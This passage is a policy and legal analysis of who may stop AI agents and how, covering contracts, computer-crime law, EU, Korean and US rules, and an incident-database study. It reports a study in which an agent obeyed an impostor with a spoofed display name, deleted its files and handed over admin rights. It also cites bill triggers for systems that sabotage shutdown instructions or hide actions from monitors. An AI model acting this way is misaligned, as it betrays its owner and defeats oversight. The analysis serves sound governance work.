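Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, sort networks by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can act alone on any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and none of them can act alone on the whole network. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority. The table applies these categories to the furniture maker.

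| Whose agent | Governance | What the company may do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | Singular | Use any of the six measures | Help from suppliers of the model or server, if its own controls fail |
| Its own, on a rented platform | Singular, but the host can also stop the agent | Use whatever controls the contract gives it | The host's help with anything else |
| A partner's | Federated | Refuse its messages and withdraw access the company gave it | The partner's agreement to a hold or termination |
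| A stranger's | Open | Refuse it entry | Action by the owner, the host or a court |

### An operator's own agents

A company may stop its own agent without meeting any of the three tests. Its duties to other people are the main limit. The furniture maker still has to pay its 30 suppliers on time, and a hospital that stops a prescription agent still has to treat its patients.

The company must also decide which employees may act. Perez describes a rule that California adopted for oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant. Any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. The furniture maker could adapt this by letting whoever receives an alert hold a payment, but letting only a manager terminate an agent.

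Someone with the right to stop an agent may not have the means. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server running its program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. A company that buys access to a model may control only the tool connections and perhaps the program's server. If it shuts down that server, the program could start again on another. If the model's provider stops answering requests, instructions the agent has already sent to its tools may still take effect.

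When a company rents the server its agent runs on, the host can stop the agent too. Its right to do so depends on the contract, which usually lets it suspend customers who break its terms or endanger others. Suspending an account over an unpaid bill resembles applying the status test, while suspending one over attacks on other computers resembles applying the contribution test. In either case, the host may suspend the whole account, including agents that have done nothing wrong.

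Legislators sometimes turn a contractual power into a duty. California's AI Transparency Act requires a company that licenses out a content-generating system to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. This is a status rule because it requires no proof that the unlabelled content harmed anyone. Other licensees can keep using the system.

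### A partner's agents

The furniture maker can stop accepting the outside agent's invoices and can close any account it has given the agent. It cannot put the agent on hold, even though the agent's next message might contain another false number. Only the supplier can do that, unless the two companies have agreed otherwise.

Without such an agreement, each company depends on the other's goodwill. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a worm that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers worked together to contain it, but one participant said the group could not force its members to do anything because they would have left.

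The EU AI Act does little to fill this gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. But Perez points out that the Act does not cover what those companies owe one another when someone has to stop the system. The Act also specifies which parties must notify which others of a risk, but it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

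Perez recommends that everyone whose cooperation a stop requires agree to a binding plan before the system goes into use. The furniture maker and its supplier could, for instance, allow each other to order a one-hour hold on suspicion and require evidence of contribution for anything longer. The supplier might reasonably be reluctant, because a customer short of cash could use the power to hold up invoices it didn't want to pay. The agreement would therefore also need a penalty for misuse.

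### Keeping a stranger's agent out

A company usually needs no permission to block an unknown agent from entering its system, because the system is its own. But American courts have disagreed about how far the law supports such blocks. Perez discusses three older cases about automated programs and unwanted messages.

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using a program that collected eBay's auction listings, on the ground that it was interfering with eBay's property. eBay had tried to block the program but failed. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court refused to extend the same legal claim to electronic messages that neither damaged a computer system nor impaired its functioning. A company can therefore have a weaker case against a harmless visitor than against one that overloads its servers.

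LinkedIn blocked software that a company called hiQ used to collect data from LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won a temporary order against the block, and an appeals court upheld the order twice. In 2022 a court found that LinkedIn's user agreement validly prohibited the collection, and hiQ accepted a permanent ban, ending a dispute of more than five years. LinkedIn won because of its contract and the settlement, so the case did not establish a general right to exclude software.

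*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whether a user's permission is enough for an AI agent to enter a website. Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in November 2025, arguing that the agent entered without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that the agent acts for the user, who is allowed to be there. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding that the agent likely needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's. An appeals court suspended the injunction later that month, which let the agent continue shopping.

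If the judge's reasoning prevails, a website could exclude an agent for its status alone, without showing that the agent had done harm. That would help a company keep out agents it cannot identify. It would also let a large retailer turn away a competitor's agents while admitting its own, and users would have less say over which agent shops for them.

### Disabling a stranger's agent on another system

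Entering someone else's computer without authorisation to disable an agent would normally fall under computer crime statutes in both the US and the UK. The main US statute, 18 U.S.C. 1030, prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation. It also prohibits deliberately causing damage without authorisation, and its definition of damage includes making a program unavailable. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits unauthorised access and unauthorised acts that are meant to impair a computer's operation, or that recklessly risk doing so. Neither statute has a specific exception for victims of an attack.

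Supporters of a wider right of self-help can point out that blocking an agent protects only the company that blocks it, since the agent can move on to another target or come back through another route. The police may take days to act, and the victim may be the only one who knows what the agent is doing. Homeowners may use reasonable force against an intruder without waiting for a court, so it can seem odd that a company has to leave an attacking program running when it knows how to stop it.

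But the victim may be wrong about whose computer it is entering. In July, a counterattack on the hacked cloud workspace that the agents were using could have destroyed an innocent customer's work and the evidence of who was responsible. The computer may also be in another country, where the victim's law gives no protection. If companies let their agents strike back automatically, two defensive systems could each mistake the other for an attacker.

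The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a US bill introduced in 2017 and again in 2019 but not passed by Congress, would have protected some victims from prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack. Victims would have had to tell the FBI first and could not destroy other people's data.

Courts can already authorise some of what supporters want. Perez cites court orders against two botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In 2010, Microsoft obtained an order that cut off internet addresses used to control the Waledac botnet. In 2011, the US government obtained one that let it replace the Coreflood botnet's control servers and send infected computers a command to stop the program. This is close to stopping a stranger's agent on a stranger's machine, except that a judge reviewed the evidence beforehand.

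The case for private self-help therefore seems strongest when no host or court can act in time and the victim can make a reversible change that affects only the attacking agent. Those conditions will rarely all hold. Even then, the victim would need good evidence that the agent was contributing to the attack, because knowing who owns it or which model version it runs would not be enough to justify breaking into somebody's computer.

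### A stop order from an impostor

People can sometimes disable an agent without breaking in. Shapira and colleagues, whose study Perez cites, documented an agent that took instructions from a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. It had inferred his identity mainly from the name and the tone of the conversation.

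This makes the line between refusing an agent and disabling it less clear. The furniture maker can surely ask the outside agent to stop sending invoices. But if the company pretended to be the supplier and told the agent to delete itself, that would be much the same as logging in and deleting the agent, and a court might well treat the two alike.

An operator should also worry about forged orders to its own agents. If each agent passes shutdown signals on to its sub-agents, a single forged order could stop a whole network. Perez argues that systems independent of the agent should verify who sent an order and carry it out. The agent then cannot obey an impostor or ignore its owner. A cryptographic signature would expose a sender using a false display name, but not one using a stolen key.

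Railways accept some false stops because passengers may see a danger before the staff do. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, and misuse is punishable by a fine. Letting anyone order a stop works less well for AI agents, since a stranger on the internet is harder to fine and can send thousands of false orders. An agent's operator could let anyone report a problem but accept stop orders only from people it has authorised.

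### What governments may order

Governments can sometimes require that an agent be stopped even when its owner wants to keep it running. The table compares the main powers, including those proposed in two bills that Congress has not passed.

| Law or bill | Who carries out the stop | What justifies it | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing the system | Not specified | None |
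| EU AI Act, article 20 | The provider, meaning the company responsible for putting the system on the market | Reason to think the system breaches the Act | Status |
| EU AI Act, article 26(5) | The deployer, meaning the organisation using the system | Reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk | Contribution, loosely |
| EU AI Act, article 79 | The operator, or a national authority if the operator fails to act | The system creates a risk and breaches the Act | Status and contribution |
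| EU AI Act, article 82 | The operator, when an authority requires it | The system complies with the Act but still creates a risk | Contribution, loosely |
| Korea, emergency shutdown | The developer, user or service provider, at a government agency's request | Imminent harm to someone's life or body | Contribution |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House bill) | The developer, on an order from Homeland Security | A serious incident involving a very large system | Status for coverage, contribution for the order |
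| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate bill) | The developer | The developer's own judgement | None |

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar control. Perez notes that the Act does not define a safe state and gives no public authority the power to use the button. For a network of agents, a safe state could depend on which agents stop first and what they have already sent.

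Articles 20 and 26(5) of the EU AI Act leave the decision to stop a system to companies. A provider may have to disable or recall a system that breaches the Act, and a deployer must suspend its use of a system that seems to create a risk. The deployer monitors the system according to the provider's instructions, so much of the information about whether to stop it comes from the company with the most to lose if it is stopped.

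Under article 79, an authority can give the operator up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system. If the operator does not comply, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system itself. That may be fast enough for a defective product but not for a payment due in ten minutes. Article 82 lets an authority act against a system that meets every legal requirement but is still dangerous, a danger that a pure status test would miss.

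Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on the job it does, so something like role helps decide which systems the Act covers. Paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so articles 14, 20 and 26 would probably not apply to the furniture maker. Those articles do not yet bind anyone, because an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

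In Korea, the head of any central government agency may request a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and whoever receives the request must comply unless they have a good reason not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies share the power and no dedicated organisation supports it. The power also would not cover a purely financial loss, such as the €48,000.

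### The two American bills

Two members of the House of Representatives, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the bill generally covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and run by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Homeland Security could issue an order after, for example, a system had sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hidden its actions from a monitor, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate, so the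 department might first require a company to limit access or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself and preserve the model's weights and records. SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents* reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for companies that don't comply.

The bill is fairly close to the combined view in the previous section, since a system's size brings it within the law but only an incident justifies an order. Homeland Security could have a company suspend one identified pattern of use, which would spare many harmless agents on the same model. However, Perez objects that the department would have to wait for an incident even if serious harm was clearly imminent. The orders would also go to the company operating the AI, not to the companies that supply its computing power.

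Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but would leave its use to the developer. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal, saying it would cause further delay.

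Paul's objection blocked the fast route, but the bill could still go through the ordinary process. The House bill was with a subcommittee when Perez wrote in early October, and neither bill had become law.

### The June 2026 directive

The US government has already caused a large shutdown of AI models without a law designed for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to that model and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

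According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. It did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

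The stop was much broader than its stated reason, which was a particular bypass that allowed misuse of the models. The order covered every use by foreigners and in effect cut off Americans as well. Restricting users by nationality also fits the problem badly, because an American could use the bypass just as easily.

The government could reply that nobody had a more precise measure ready. Anthropic restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training software to block the bypass. That took more than two weeks, and a temporary suspension may have been reasonable in the meantime if the danger was serious. But outsiders cannot judge whether the danger was serious, because the government did not disclose its evidence.

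### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, he set aside 80 to develop his method. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. For each incident, they read a summary and up to eight reports, then recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez settled their disagreements by applying rules he had fixed in advance and reviewing difficult cases himself.

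He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of them, or about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system. He did not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop. The 241 stops break down as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 |
| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or infrastructure provider | 34 |
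| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez judged that someone could have used an existing means in 340. In the other 632, he judged that a stop was possible but that something was missing, either legal or institutional authority (506) or technology (126). This seems to support his view that the law is the main obstacle.

The pattern was reversed for agents. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved systems that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision, and many of those were vehicles and robots. Where a stop was possible but absent, these systems lacked the technology in 30 cases and the authority in 5. They were also stopped more often (32%, compared with 18% for systems with no such autonomy). The study therefore gives little reason to think that new legal powers alone would make networks of agents easier to stop.

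The figures have other weaknesses, most of which Perez acknowledges. People are less likely to report an incident if someone quietly prevented the harm, so the database probably understates how often stops succeed. In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed 5. He had decided in advance to classify deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which pushed up the count of 506.

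Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or make it possible to stop one. Of those, only the EU AI Act, one of Korea's two laws and Vietnam's AI law apply to a system in operation. He left out laws on particular activities, such as driving, so regulators have powers over some AI systems that he did not count.

### Contesting a stop and paying for a wrong one

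Stop orders can be mistaken, so the people affected need a way to challenge them. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, which makes sense in an emergency. But Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on orders and no conditions for restarting a system. He recommends that emergency orders give reasons, expire unless the government shows again that they are necessary, and specify what would end them.

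Winning a court case against a shutdown may not help much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the moratorium because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Critics often make the same objection to the status test. The government replaced the moratorium with another that had the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that this did not breach the judge's order. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

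The AI laws that Perez surveyed do not settle who pays for a wrongful stop, so ordinary contract and negligence law will probably decide. If the furniture maker stops its own payments agent by mistake, suppliers may have a claim for late payment. If the company's host suspends the agent by mistake, their contract may limit what the company can recover. If the company turns away a stranger's agent, the stranger will often have no claim, because the company never promised to admit it.

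A person harmed by a stop also has to prove who ordered it. In a 1997 Maryland case that Perez cites, *Holzhauer v. Saks*, an escalator stopped suddenly and a customer fell. The court would not presume that the store was negligent, since anyone nearby could have pressed the emergency button. People harmed by a false stop order could face the same difficulty if an operator's agents accept unsigned orders. Signed orders and a log that the agents cannot alter would show who was responsible.

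When a private party stops an agent, the owner's only formal remedy is usually a lawsuit, and the LinkedIn case shows how long that can take. So when the furniture maker blocks the outside agent, it should tell the supplier why and name a person who can lift the block.
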